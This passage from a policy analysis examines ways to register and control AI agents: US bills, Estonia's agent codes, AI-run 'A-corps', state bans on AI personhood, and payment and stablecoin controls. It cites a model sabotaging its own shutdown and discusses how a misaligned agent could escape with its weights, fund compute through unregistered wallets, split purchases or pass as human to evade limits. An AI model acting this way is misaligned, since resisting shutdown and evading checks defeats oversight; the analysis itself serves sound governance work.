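The AI AGENT Act has the clearest registration rule. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, published a draft in June and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as pending before the Senate Commerce Committee. Warner's office says in *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) that the bill would create a registry for "trusted AI agents" at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition.

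The June draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would give users of online platforms with more than 50 million American customers the right to let an agent shop, post or manage settings for them. Before an agent could use a platform's special interface, its provider would have to register with the FTC. This includes people who run an agent only for themselves. The FTC could accept a provider's own statement that it meets the terms, and the FTC or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The FTC could remove providers from the register if their agents break their duties to users, and it would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine.

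The bill has large gaps as a control on accumulation. It would let platforms refuse an agent whose provider has not registered, whereas Hadfield would require them to. It mostly pushes platforms to admit agents, since they would have to accept registered agents on fair terms and report to the FTC when they refused one on security or privacy grounds. The rules cover only agents that a user has expressly authorised, so an unsponsored agent falls outside the definition. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July seem to fall outside it too, although Warner cited that attack when he introduced the bill. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill also does not deal with an agent that operates a user's browser and appears to the platform as the user.

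The draft includes some financial provisions. Personal finance services count as platforms if they are large enough, and agents may not use a customer's financial accounts to the customer's detriment. The FTC would write the rules together with banking regulators and could also set narrower terms for agents in sensitive markets. But the draft has no cap on what an agent may earn or hold, and a company that rents servers to businesses would probably not count as a consumer platform. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill leaves open who bears the loss when an agent acts without authority, so it registers providers without making them full sponsors. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, reads the bill as a consumer protection measure meant to give people independent agents and stop platforms from supplying agents that secretly work against them.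 The gaps are not really defects in a bill with that purpose.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would tell the standards institute NIST to write standards within a year. Sabin (2026), in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, reports that organisations following them would keep a continuous inventory of their agents and tamper-proof logs of what the agents do. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them. Gottheimer describes the bill in stronger terms in IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), saying that it "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country". A hospital could use its inventory to find an agent that nobody approved, but the inventory would not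 reveal an agent that pays for its own server at a cloud company.

The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act is narrower still. According to MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots* (2026), it would require AI-powered web crawlers, programs that collect the contents of websites, to disclose their identity and purpose. Sabin wrote in September that AI bills had made little progress in this Congress. Any of the three bills that has not passed when the Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

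Estonia's government has gone further than the US government, though with a smaller scheme. It announced in June that agents would get personal ID numbers so that people would not have to hand over their whole digital identity to a bot (Stan, 2026, *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*). Ilves (2026), in *Built for Delegation*, says the plan only extends to agents the system through which Estonians already let others act for them online, contrary to many headlines suggesting that agents would gain legal rights.

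The resulting "agent code" would link an agent to a person in a shared register, where authorities could look up whom it acts for. The first plan allowed both people and companies to register several agents. *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reports that the government has since narrowed it to one agent per individual and will assess the results before going further. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the cabinet approved the bill on 12 November as an amendment to the Public Information Act. Parliament still has to pass it. Registration would be voluntary, so the register would cover only the agents of people who want to be identifiable.

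Elsewhere, existing rules mostly concern AI systems and their makers. Hadfield notes that China registers algorithms and chatbots. Such a register can identify the company that provides a chatbot, but not the user whose agent is renting servers with it. The articles of the European Union's AI Act that Kolt cites require human oversight of some systems and monitoring after they go on sale, and place further duties on anyone who substantially modifies them. These duties could make a provider more careful, but they don't require a named sponsor for each running agent. Blycha and colleagues examine policies in Singapore, Australia, Canada and the United States. They argue that governments will struggle to meet their stated aims for AI without a legal register like the one they propose, which suggests that none of the four countries has one yet.

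### Privacy, security and control of the register

A personal agent may have information about its user's illnesses, travel and relationships. If a register recorded what each agent did and with whom, the state could learn this without asking the user. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu acknowledge the danger, especially where one central registry holds the data. They propose collecting little data, using pseudonyms, and leaving sensitive records with a neutral third party that would disclose them only through a legal process after an agent has caused harm. Like other pseudonyms, these would hide an agent's total purchases, and nobody would have grounds to link them until the agent had harmed someone.

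An alternative would be to require registration only for agents used by businesses and governments. This would spare most people the requirement, but a misaligned agent could then gather resources through a personal account. A threshold based on spending would be a better way to limit resource acquisition, although an agent could stay under it by splitting its purchases.

Small users also have reason to worry about cost. Under the AI AGENT Act, a hobbyist who runs one agent on a large platform would have to register like a company with a million customers, and the agent would have the same duties of care and record-keeping. Letting providers vouch for themselves keeps registration cheap but makes it easier to register under false pretences. A bond would be more reliable but would exclude people who cannot afford one. Werbach's levels are a sensible compromise, since a person whose agent compares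 flight prices needs only an identifier, while a trading firm can afford the bond. Kolt raises the related concern that if courts expect more of specialised agents, rich developers may avoid making them and leave the work to smaller companies whose agents are less safe.

The Estonian debate has mostly been about security. The government allowed only 12 days for comments on the draft, and practitioners, state bodies and lawyers all criticised it, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), an article in the Estonian business paper Деловые ведомости. Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of objections. It called the draft incomplete and contradictory, and said adopting it in that form could be dangerous. No ministry approved the draft by the deadline, although the State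 Chancellery did.

Arne Ansper, a development manager at Cybernetica, told the Estonian broadcaster ERR that a code in a register does not prove that a request comes from the registered agent. The agent would need authentication and a means of signing as strong as the ID card that Estonians use to prove this. He warned that if people gave broad powers to an agent with weaker protection, an attacker could target the agent instead of the card, and the country's overall security would fall.

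Liina Vahtras, the minister for the economy and industry, thinks the state should regulate agents because people already let them read email, check bank balances and buy flights, sometimes with credit card details. She says the code helps people distinguish their own actions from those of a machine acting in their name, and does not give the agent an identity of its own. Her description of the risk is convincing, but it does not answer Ansper, because someone who gives an agent a code may still give it a credit card. Limiting the scheme to one agent per person at least keeps the first mistakes small, but it would be safer if the code came with strong authentication and narrow permissions.

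Finally, whoever runs the register gains power over everyone who depends on agents. Hadfield's off-switch, which could stop a fraudulent agent within minutes, could also stop the agents of a newspaper or a political opponent as quickly. Goodman raises this concern about the AI AGENT Act. The Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that the president may fire the heads of independent agencies, and she thinks the registration requirement may assume a more independent FTC than now exists. The June draft gives companies some protection. It bars certification bodies from getting most of their revenue from a single platform or agent provider. It also lets a provider appeal to the FTC when a platform shuts out its agent on security or privacy grounds, though this does little to protect the provider from the FTC itself.

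Werbach would keep the register on a blockchain so that no single office held the records, but someone would still have to decide which agents to remove. Blycha and colleagues list how to govern the registry as an open question. That question matters more as the duty to check the register gets stricter. An agent that an official has wrongly removed can still find work elsewhere if only a few platforms consult the register, but if every bank and cloud company has to consult it, the agent's owner may be out of business before a court hears the case.

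## Registered companies run by AI as the only way for agents to own property

A court can order an agent's sponsor to pay damages, but it cannot fine the agent, because the law does not recognise an agent as owning anything. Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a type of company that humans would own and AIs would run. Agents could hold property and make contracts only through A-corps, so a court could punish an agent by taking its company's assets.

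### Thin and thick identity

In an example from Arbel and colleagues, someone asks an AI assistant to speed up a home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's AI and brings in several cheap open-weight agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of the systems had connected the house to a defence contractor's network without permission. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody can work out which system made the decision.

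Thin identity means linking each action of an AI to a human. Most IDs and registers are meant to establish this link, which would let the FBI find out whose agent made the connection. Thick identity means telling agents apart from one another by sorting AI systems into lasting units, each with stable, coherent goals. The FBI could then determine whether to treat the 17 copies as one agent or as 17.

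Thin identity is enough if the law only needs to punish humans. Arbel and colleagues think the law will often need to do more, and compare an agent to a Wal-Mart employee who commits murder. It would be absurd if the law could hold only Wal-Mart liable, since the company may have had no warning, while the employee could have chosen not to kill. Like Wal-Mart, an agent's user may often have no warning of the harm.

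Sanctions have to reach the right agent. One copy of an agent could always take the blame for another, in which case punishing it would not deter the other. Copies could also care only about what they achieve together, and then punishing one while the other keeps the money would deter neither. Arbel and colleagues cite tests in which OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, sabotaged its own shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when researchers told them that no other copy existed. This suggests that some models treat a copy's survival as partly their own.

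### How an A-corp would work

The founder of an A-corp would have to disclose who owns it, which many US states do not require for a limited liability company. A sale of the company would take effect only once the parties had recorded it publicly. The owner would give an AI manager a secret key, and a national registry would publish the matching public key. A bank could use that key to check the manager's signature in well under a second.

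The manager could issue narrower credentials to other AIs, much like the film studio's $100 credential. The registry could also list these limits for suppliers to check before accepting an order.

Any act signed with an A-corp's credentials would count as the company's act. An ordinary employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee acted outside the job, but an A-corp could not, because the AIs inside it would have no separate legal identity. Courts would therefore not have to decide how many agents took part in the break-in at the defence contractor.

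Owners would have limited liability, so they could lose what they had invested but usually not their other property. Arbel and colleagues argue that this would encourage people to use A-corps, and that making owners pay for harm they could not have prevented would not deter anyone. Courts could still hold owners personally liable for fraud, for mixing their own money with the company's or for giving it too little capital. Like a poor sponsor, an A-corp with few assets would have little to lose. The proposal relies mostly on courts and cautious customers to deal with such companies.

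### Why managers would guard the keys

The argument that A-corps would behave like single agents starts from the resource constraint thesis, the claim that agents need resources whatever their goals. If the law recognises an AI's property only inside an A-corp, the AIs in charge depend on the company's assets to pursue their goals. An AI manager that defrauds a customer and loses the lawsuit has less to spend on its goals. The risk of this loss can deter a manager that feels no fear, as long as it takes into account that some actions would leave it with fewer resources.

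The same dependence gives a manager reason to be careful about sharing its keys. Arbel and colleagues imagine one copy of Claude told to book a flight to Istanbul and another told to book one to Copenhagen. If the first gives the second full access to the company's money, the second may book the user a flight to Copenhagen. The first could instead let the second compare prices for a car to the airport, then let it book the car, and extend its permissions only as trust grows. An AI with very different goals could still do useful work under narrow permissions, in return for a small share of the company's resources to use as it liked.

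Some managers will trust an AI whose goals conflict with their own. The manager and that AI would then probably race to spend the company's money on their own projects until the company could no longer pay for compute. Over time, most of the surviving A-corps would be those whose AIs worked towards compatible goals. The law could then treat each company as one agent, even if nobody outside it knew how many AIs it contained.

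This argument is more convincing about why agents would guard their keys than about why they would obey the law. Any agent with money has reason to stop other agents from taking it. But competition favours whatever keeps a company solvent, and undetected fraud can do that as well as honest trade. To persuade sceptics that agents respond to legal incentives, Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as the payoffs change. This shows that models can respond to payoffs in a game, but a misaligned agent would have to estimate for itself how likely the authorities were to detect its fraud.

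The agent's reward for good behaviour also depends on the owner. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that owners might not want AIs to spend company money on the AIs' own goals, and could withdraw all the assets as dividends and close the company. They suggest that an owner might find it profitable to let the AIs use some of the assets as a kind of salary. If owners rarely did this, a misaligned agent would have little reason to value the company's wealth.

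### An escaped copy without a company

An agent might secretly copy its model weights to a server outside its developer's control. Arbel and colleagues compare weights in a folder to "DNA in a test tube" because they do nothing until someone runs them. Running them takes compute. If agents could own property only through A-corps (registered companies run by AI), the copy would have no company through which to buy compute and would be "effectively unbanked". A seller would rather deal with an A-corp, which it could sue over an unpaid bill. The original agent could share its company's money with the copy, but would then have less for itself.

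The right to sue matters most to a seller who gives credit or signs a long lease. If a customer pays in advance for an hour on a server, the seller takes little risk, whoever the customer is. The AI copy may also have money it can spend in a self-custodied wallet, even though the law does not recognise it as the owner.

The cost of sharing would not stop a rich A-corp either. If the company has $1 million and the escaped copy's server costs $500 a month, supporting the copy would use 0.6 percent of the company's assets in a year. The seller would see a valid credential from a registered company and have no reason to ask what was running on the server. An agent that can lawfully own a company may therefore be better able to support an unregistered copy than one that cannot.

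### Duties on both sides of a sale

Businesses might use A-corps voluntarily, because customers like to know whom they can sue. Arbel and colleagues give four reasons why too few would do so. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it, so had no chance to check its credentials. A deceptive agent may present false credentials. Some counterparties, such as money launderers, are complicit and want secrecy themselves. Others would choose not to check, because checking costs money and a seller who never asked can claim not to have known.

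They therefore want a mandate that covers both agents and the businesses that deal with them. Agents that take economically significant actions would have to register through an A-corp and show its credentials, and businesses would have to check those credentials. A seller who failed to check might share liability for any harm the agent caused, and an unregistered agent would lose access to the legitimate financial system. Presenting false credentials could be a crime. Sellers would not normally learn the human owner's name, just as a shop can accept a credit card while the bank keeps the cardholder's details. A lighter version of the mandate would cover only risky areas such as finance, healthcare and driving.

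As with Hadfield's duty to check, an agent could avoid the rule by passing for a human, since people buying things for themselves would face no new checks.

Some sellers would break the law for money. Suppose an unregistered agent offers $10,000 for compute, of which $2,000 would be the seller's profit. If the penalty is $50,000 and the authorities catch one such sale in ten, the expected penalty is $5,000 and the seller will refuse. The sale becomes worthwhile if the agent pays at least $3,000 extra. The mandate would then work like a 30 percent tax on unregistered agents' purchases, which would slow their growth without preventing it. If the authorities caught only one sale in a hundred, the expected penalty would fall to $500 and the seller would accept the ordinary price.

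Sellers in other countries may face no penalty. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, wants to ban businesses run by algorithms, arguing that they would mostly be useful for crime, but worries that they would move to wherever the rules were weakest. Arbel and colleagues reply that the United States could still control access to its market and to compute. Those controls would work well against a company that needs American customers, but less well against an agent that needs only a server, which could be in any country.

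### A legal way to get rich

The A-corp proposal does not cap what an agent may accumulate. A well-run company could grow from $10,000 to $10 million without breaking any rule, and its AI managers would decide how to spend the money. Lawful ownership by itself therefore increases how much agents control.

Arbel and colleagues defend letting AI-run companies (A-corps) own property against the worry about "treacherous turns", in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to pursue harmful goals openly. They argue that a misaligned agent would seek resources anyway, and that without A-corps it would do so in less visible ways. A court can find and confiscate money held by a registered company. They also argue that an agent prospering lawfully has more to lose by breaking the law, and that other A-corps that depend on trade would have reason to help stop one that went rogue. Companies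 that had to guard against disloyal AIs inside them would, they add, develop monitoring tools that humans could use too.

A simple model shows how far the threat of confiscation reaches. Let V be the value to the agent of continuing to obey the law, G the value of an illegal plan that succeeds, and s the chance of success. If failure would cost the agent everything, it gains on average by trying the plan when

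s × G > V

Suppose V is $1 million and G is $100 million. The threat of confiscation deters the agent as long as the agent's chance of success is below 1 percent. If the company doubles in value, the threshold rises to 2 percent, which supports the reply about prosperity. But the extra money may also buy compute, allies and better security. If these raise the chance of success from 0.5 to 3 percent, the agent becomes more dangerous because the threat no longer deters it. Confiscation doesn't deter an agent that is certain to succeed, so the threat should work better against fraud than against an attempt to escape the legal system altogether.

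Help from other A-corps would also depend on whether they had different goals. If thousands of them ran on the same misaligned model, they might join the rebellion. Arbel and colleagues suggest that governments could require developers to vary how they train models, so that AIs do not all have the same goals. They do not claim that A-corps would solve the alignment problem by themselves.

Another objection is that humans could gradually lose control of the economy to an oligarchy of AIs, even if every A-corp obeyed the law. Arbel and colleagues answer that AI will become a large part of the economy anyway, and that the profits may otherwise go to the few companies that develop it. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who lose their jobs, or to everyone. Voters could also keep AIs out of critical sectors or tie a company's permitted size to its record of trustworthiness.

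Governments can tax AI developers too, so being taxable is not a special advantage of A-corps. A limit on the size of A-corps would restrain accumulation directly, and a public register of owners would make the limit easier to enforce. But legislators would have to set it early, while A-corps were still too small to have much influence over them.

### States that deny AI legal personhood

Some American legislators want the law to declare that an AI can never be a legal person. A legal person can have rights and duties, such as the right to own property and the duty to answer a lawsuit. Both humans and companies are legal persons. In *Why States Are Right To Reject AI Legal Personhood*, Terjesen and Ryall (2026) call refusing to extend this status to AI "a necessary line".

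AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) opposes these laws but gives a safety argument for them. A powerful AI could use the right to own property, make contracts or control companies to gather wealth and political influence at everyone else's expense. The article adds that a sufficiently powerful AI might do this without any rights.

Supporters also worry that companies would use an AI's legal status to avoid blame. In Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, legal commentator Forrest says liability might stop at the AI or pass up to its parent company. That would depend partly on whether the parent had respected the formal separation between them and could have foreseen the AI's behaviour. Victims who can now sue the company directly might first have to show that liability passes up to it.

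By September 2026 legislators had introduced such bills in 12 states, and four had become law, according to AI Frontiers. The four laws differ in strength:

- **Idaho (2022).** Artificial intelligence "shall not be granted personhood", along with animals, the environment and inanimate objects.
- **North Dakota (2023).** The original bill prohibited personhood for AI, but legislators replaced the ban with a general definition of "person". Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, concludes that the final law does not forbid AI personhood as such, although AI Frontiers counts it as a ban.
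- **Utah (2024).** No government body may grant legal personhood to an AI or recognise it in one.
- **Tennessee (2026).** The word "person" in the state's laws does not include AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware or any machine. The legislative tracker FastDemocracy records that this became law in April.

Legislators in other states have proposed similar bills. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March, but the last step listed in PolicyRisk's *Oklahoma HB 3546* is its arrival on the Senate's list of bills awaiting a vote on 21 April. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from personhood, but Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported in November that legislators were unlikely to pass any AI rules before their December deadline. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would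 ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that a Democratic representative is introducing a bill that would prevent people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

More states may follow, because the bills are easy to copy and have met little resistance. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of research on the bills, reports that many have nearly identical text and that almost nobody has organised against them. It leaves open whether personhood would make AI safer, by giving it reasons to behave well, or more dangerous, by letting it accumulate resources lawfully, and it favours waiting to legislate. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) similarly criticises the laws as premature and too categorical.

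### What these laws change for an agent

The laws have little immediate effect because AI systems already had no legal rights. According to AI Frontiers, their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood in future cases.

State measures against AI personhood also leave the legal status of companies unchanged. The sponsor of Utah's bill said it limited personhood to human beings, but Liebman points out that corporations keep theirs. The statute reprinted in *Idaho Legislation* preserves the status of every kind of business that Idaho recognised before July 2022. In the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), sponsors cited AI systems serving as chief executives among their reasons, but the Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 849*, as introduced, still included a corporation, firm, company or association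 in its definition of a "person". Arbel and colleagues note that Tennessee and Wyoming also recognise organisations that software governs by a "consensus algorithm". Software can therefore help to run a legal person in Tennessee, although it cannot be one itself.

The effect on an agent depends on how it holds its money.

| Where the money is | Under the four state laws | Under the A-corp mandate |
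|---|---|---|
| The user's own account | No change; the money is the user's | The agent needs A-corp credentials to trade |
| An ordinary company with a human owner | No change; the company owns the money | The agent needs A-corp credentials to trade |
| A wallet whose key only the agent has | The agent has no legal claim to the money but can still send it | Businesses must refuse to deal with the agent |
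| An A-corp | Uncertain, since no state has created this type of company | The company owns the money and its AI managers can spend it |

An A-corp might be lawful even in Utah, because the legal person would be the company and not the AIs running it. The position in Idaho is less clear, since its statute expressly protects only types of business that existed before July 2022. AI Frontiers reports that the stricter bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would bar AIs from owning property or holding corporate office. That could rule out an AI manager, but not a human director who approves whatever an agent proposes. Delaware already requires directors to be human. Gaps in existing company law also make it possible to leave a company with no human in charge.

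Some bills might do more to identify a responsible human. The Missouri House bill defines an AI's "owner" as any person or company that creates, controls, deploys or operates it. This would give victims several people to pursue, though not if the agent's creator was anonymous and nobody else was running it.

None of the four laws stops an agent from spending money through a human's account, so they do little to limit what agents can acquire. AI Frontiers suggests that legislators could instead ban AI access to bank accounts or the stock market. That would limit accumulation more directly, but it would also block many useful agents, and banks would have to detect when a customer had handed an account to software.

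## Identity checks by banks, card networks and stablecoin issuers

Banks would have to enforce a ban on AI access to bank accounts, and there is a broader case for putting controls on agents at payment firms. An agent can buy from millions of sellers, but most of the money passes through a small number of card networks, banks and stablecoin issuers. Governments already license most of these firms, and banks already have to identify their customers. Giving these firms another duty would be much easier than making every online shop check a register.

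The International Monetary Fund (IMF) note *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026) also gives a technical reason. Payment systems follow fixed rules, while an agent may respond differently to the same request on different days. Davidovic and Tourpe would let agents choose what to buy but have rule-based software decide whether a payment may go ahead. Such a control works the same way whatever the agent's goals are.

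Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) summarises a June meeting whose participants took a similar view. They thought regulated firms were best placed to build trusted payment services for agents, because merchants would accept agents that those firms backed. Some also worried that if regulators could reach only these firms, the firms would carry the whole burden while the companies that write the agents' software stayed unregulated.

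### A purchase by card

Suppose the film studio lets its agent spend up to $100 a month on a company card to rent rendering machines, without asking for approval each time. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent cover different parts of such a purchase, and a seller doesn't have to use all three.

Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent first drafts two permissions, called mandates. One covers what it may buy and from whom. The other covers payment and can include limits such as a total budget, a range for each payment, a list of payees and how often the agent may pay, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. A manager at the studio sees both mandates on a screen that no language model controls and signs them after a fingerprint or similar check. The mandates include the agent's public key,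 so an agent without the matching secret key cannot use them.

The agent then visits a cloud company's website, where it must show that it is not a malicious bot. Visa vets agents before giving each one a signing key, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. Under Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), the agent signs its requests, and the seller checks the signatures against public keys in a registry. Each signature applies only to that seller's website and to either browsing or paying, and it carries a timestamp to prevent reuse.

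The agent picks a machine that costs $60, and the cloud company signs the order. The agent signs a final version of each mandate for this order and sends the payment mandate to a credential provider, the firm that supplies the payment details. If the purchase fits the limits, the credential provider issues a token that the cloud company can use to charge the card. The cloud company checks the other mandate against the order, and its payment processor checks that the token was meant for this purchase. AP2 requires ordinary software to make these checks because "the Agent itself is a potential attacker".

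If the machine costs $102, the purchase fails, or the seller can ask the manager to approve it in person. Enforcing the $100 limit across several purchases again requires a running total. Under AP2, the agent should not reuse a mandate unless a seller has rejected the earlier attempt, but a misaligned agent might ignore that rule, so the credential provider has to keep its own count. If the agent could use cards from two providers, each would see only part of the spending.

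EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for payment cards, has drafted a possible solution. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a shopper who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. Each purchase may look fine on its own, even when the latest one takes the total over the monthly limit. EMVCo's proposed "Intent Services" would let payment firms look up and manage the same permission, so they could keep a shared total of the agent's spending.

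If the studio later disputes the charge, the firms involved need evidence of what it approved. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) provides this through three linked signatures:

- The credential provider signs a credential for the user, which lasts about a year.
- The user signs the agent's permission, which lasts between 24 hours and 30 days.
- The agent signs the details of one purchase, which are valid for about five minutes.

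Anyone investigating the dispute can follow these signatures from the purchase back to the studio. AP2's mandates and signed receipts serve the same purpose. The card networks' rules and the courts still determine who should win. Davidovic and Tourpe note that under existing rules it is hard to tell unauthorised use from a user's negligence when an agent sends money to the wrong place.

These signatures can show that $60 went to an approved cloud company for an approved product, but not what the agent ran on the machine it rented. A misaligned agent could stay within the spending limit and still use part of the machine's capacity for its own purposes.

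The card schemes are still at an early stage. The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind passkeys, announced in April that it would turn AP2 and Verifiable Intent into common specifications. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the layer that defines a user's consent and Verifiable Intent as the layer that proves it. Both are voluntary, and the version of Verifiable Intent that Mastercard published in March was a 0.1 draft. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the alliance's working group on payments. A new group on agent authentication, chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on how users delegate tasks to agents and how services recognise those agents.

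### The same purchase by stablecoin

The agent could instead rent the machine through x402, a payment scheme. The cloud company's server replies to the agent's request with a price, the stablecoin it accepts and an address to pay. The agent uses the secret key of its self-custodied wallet to sign an order to pay $60 in USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by Circle.

Circle's developer documentation lists six fields in such an order, and none is for a name. The fields are the payer's address, the recipient's address, the amount, the earliest and latest times at which the order is valid, and a number that prevents anyone from using the order twice.

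A facilitator, a service that processes the payment, then makes the seven checks in x402's *Exact Scheme*. It checks the signature, the wallet's balance, the amount and the time limits. It also checks that the order is unused and is for the agreed token and blockchain. Finally, it simulates the transfer to see whether it would succeed. None of these checks establishes who the payer is or whether a person approved the purchase.

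| Question | Card with AP2 and Visa's protocol | x402 with a self-custodied wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | The card issuer has identified the studio | No check |
| Did the studio authorise the purchase? | The seller and the credential provider check signed mandates | No check |
| Is this a recognised agent? | The seller checks the agent's signature against a registry | No check |
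| Is there a spending limit? | The credential provider enforces the limits in the mandate | Only the wallet's balance, unless the owner has added a limit |
| Is the payment valid? | The payment processor checks the token | The facilitator makes the seven checks |
| Can the customer dispute it? | Yes, under the card network's rules | The transfer is final unless the seller agrees to a refund |

If the wallet belongs to the studio, the studio is still legally responsible, although the cloud company may not know that. If the agent opened the wallet itself and earned the money in it, there may be nobody to hold responsible.

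Sellers and wallet owners can add some of the missing checks. AP2 includes a sample in which an agent has signed mandates and pays through x402. Davidovic and Tourpe also describe ERC-6900, a standard for wallets whose software can limit spending and restrict recipients. An owner could give an agent such a wallet but keep the power to change the limits. This would limit how the agent uses the owner's money, but an agent with its own income could open an ordinary wallet without limits.

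Headline figures may overstate the size of the stablecoin route. According to Clifford Chance, x402 had reportedly handled more than 150 million transactions by June 2026. It said volumes had since fallen substantially, and participants wondered whether incentives had created much of the early demand.

### How an issuer freezes tokens

A stablecoin's issuer can still freeze the tokens of an agent that has passed none of these identity checks. A program on the blockchain records how many tokens each address holds, and every transfer has to go through it. The programs for USDC and Tether's USDT, the two largest dollar stablecoins, include a list of blocked addresses that only the issuer can change. Both programs reject transfers from a blocked address, and USDC's also rejects transfers to one. An agent whose address is blocked still has its secret key, but it cannot spend the tokens. Tether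 can also destroy frozen tokens and issue replacements to someone else, such as the victim of a theft.

An issuer needs only an address to freeze tokens, so a freeze can work even on an unsponsored agent. However, someone first has to connect the address to wrongdoing, and the agent may have moved its money by then. An agent that earns its money honestly may give the issuer no grounds to act. Circle can freeze USDC but not another issuer's tokens, and nobody can freeze bitcoin in this way because it has no issuer. If copies of an agent hold separate wallets, the issuer has to find each one. An agent that spreads $10,000 evenly over 100 wallets loses only $100 to a single freeze, unless an investigator links the wallets. The roundtable's participants pointed out that existing tools can trace money from wallet to wallet, but software can create millions of wallets in seconds.

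### Know Your Agent

Payment firms call identity checks adapted to agents "Know Your Agent" (KYA). Some identify the human behind an agent, and others identify the agent itself.

The first signature in Verifiable Intent ties a key on a device to a cardholder whom the credential provider knows, so it is a check on the human. One arrangement in AP2's *Agent Authorization* also relies on a credential for the user, and the seller trusts the credential's issuer to make sure the user consented. Checking the human gives a seller someone to pursue but reveals little about how the agent behaves.

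Visa vets agents, and its *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* calls those that pass "Visa-approved". A merchant who verifies such an agent's signature has reason to think that it is not a malicious bot. If the user agrees, the agent can also pass on information that identifies them. Without this information, the merchant may not know who the customer is.

ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, focuses even more on the agent. It defines three registries that anyone can read. The identity registry gives each agent a number and links that number to a file describing what the agent does and how to contact it. The reputation registry holds feedback from those who have dealt with the agent. The validation registry records the results when other people or programs check the agent's work.

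The owner of an entry is a blockchain address, and the entry does not have to name a person or company. The owner could therefore be a self-custodied wallet that belongs only to the agent. A seller who looked up the entry might find a record of hundreds of satisfied clients but no person or company to sue. That record could be accurate, since a misaligned agent may have good reason to do honest work while it saves money.

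An agent with two years of favourable reviews would lose something by cheating a customer, but reputation would restrain agents more if a good record were harder to replace. An agent with a bad record can register again from a new address, and someone with many addresses can write reviews of their own agent. Visa's approval is harder to replace because the agent has to pass vetting again.

Davidovic and Tourpe think regulators should consider requiring agents' identities to be linked to legal entities, which would combine the two kinds of check. Participants at the roundtable discussed a signed credential, much like the delegation token described earlier, that would let even a copy that exists for a few minutes prove whom it acts for. A firm could then count the purchases of all a sponsor's copies towards one total. Checking only the agent would not allow this if each copy had its own entry.

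Some participants at the meeting thought agents didn't need an identity. They called the issue a red herring and thought the law could treat agents like other software. This makes sense when a shop runs an agent on its own website, because the shop is plainly responsible, but it helps less with an unsponsored agent.

### What regulators have said and required

Current rules mostly apply to firms and their human customers. Banks in the United States must make the know-your-customer checks described earlier whether or not the customer plans to use an agent, but the rules do not require the agent to have its own identity.

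The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, extended its standards to cryptocurrency firms in 2019. Under these standards, exchanges and companies that hold crypto for customers should identify those customers and pass on the names of the sender and recipient with larger transfers. The standards are not laws, so their effect depends on each country's legislation. They apply to firms and generally do not cover a payment between two self-custodied wallets with no such firm involved. An x402 payment can be made this way, although a facilitator might have duties depending on what it does and where.

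The GENIUS Act, the main US stablecoin law, was enacted in July 2025 and takes effect by 18 January 2027. It makes licensed issuers financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act. They will have to identify their account holders, monitor transactions, comply with sanctions and be technically able to block or freeze tokens. The Act leaves much of the detail to the Treasury and other regulators.

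The duty to freeze matters more for agents than the duty to identify account holders. An agent that receives tokens from a client, rather than buying them directly from the issuer, does not become the issuer's customer. The issuer may therefore never learn who controls the agent's wallet unless the agent tries to exchange the tokens with it for dollars.

British policy on agent payments is less settled. Participants in Clifford Chance's roundtable reported in June that the Bank of England was consulting on rules for stablecoins large enough to affect the whole financial system. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates most British financial firms, was running a trial scheme for stablecoin issuers. The Treasury had signalled that its planned payments reform would cover agents, and participants also expected guidance from the FCA. Some thought an existing licence for firms that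 start payments from a customer's bank account could already cover many agents. In that case, the agent's operator would need the licence or have to work through a firm that had one.

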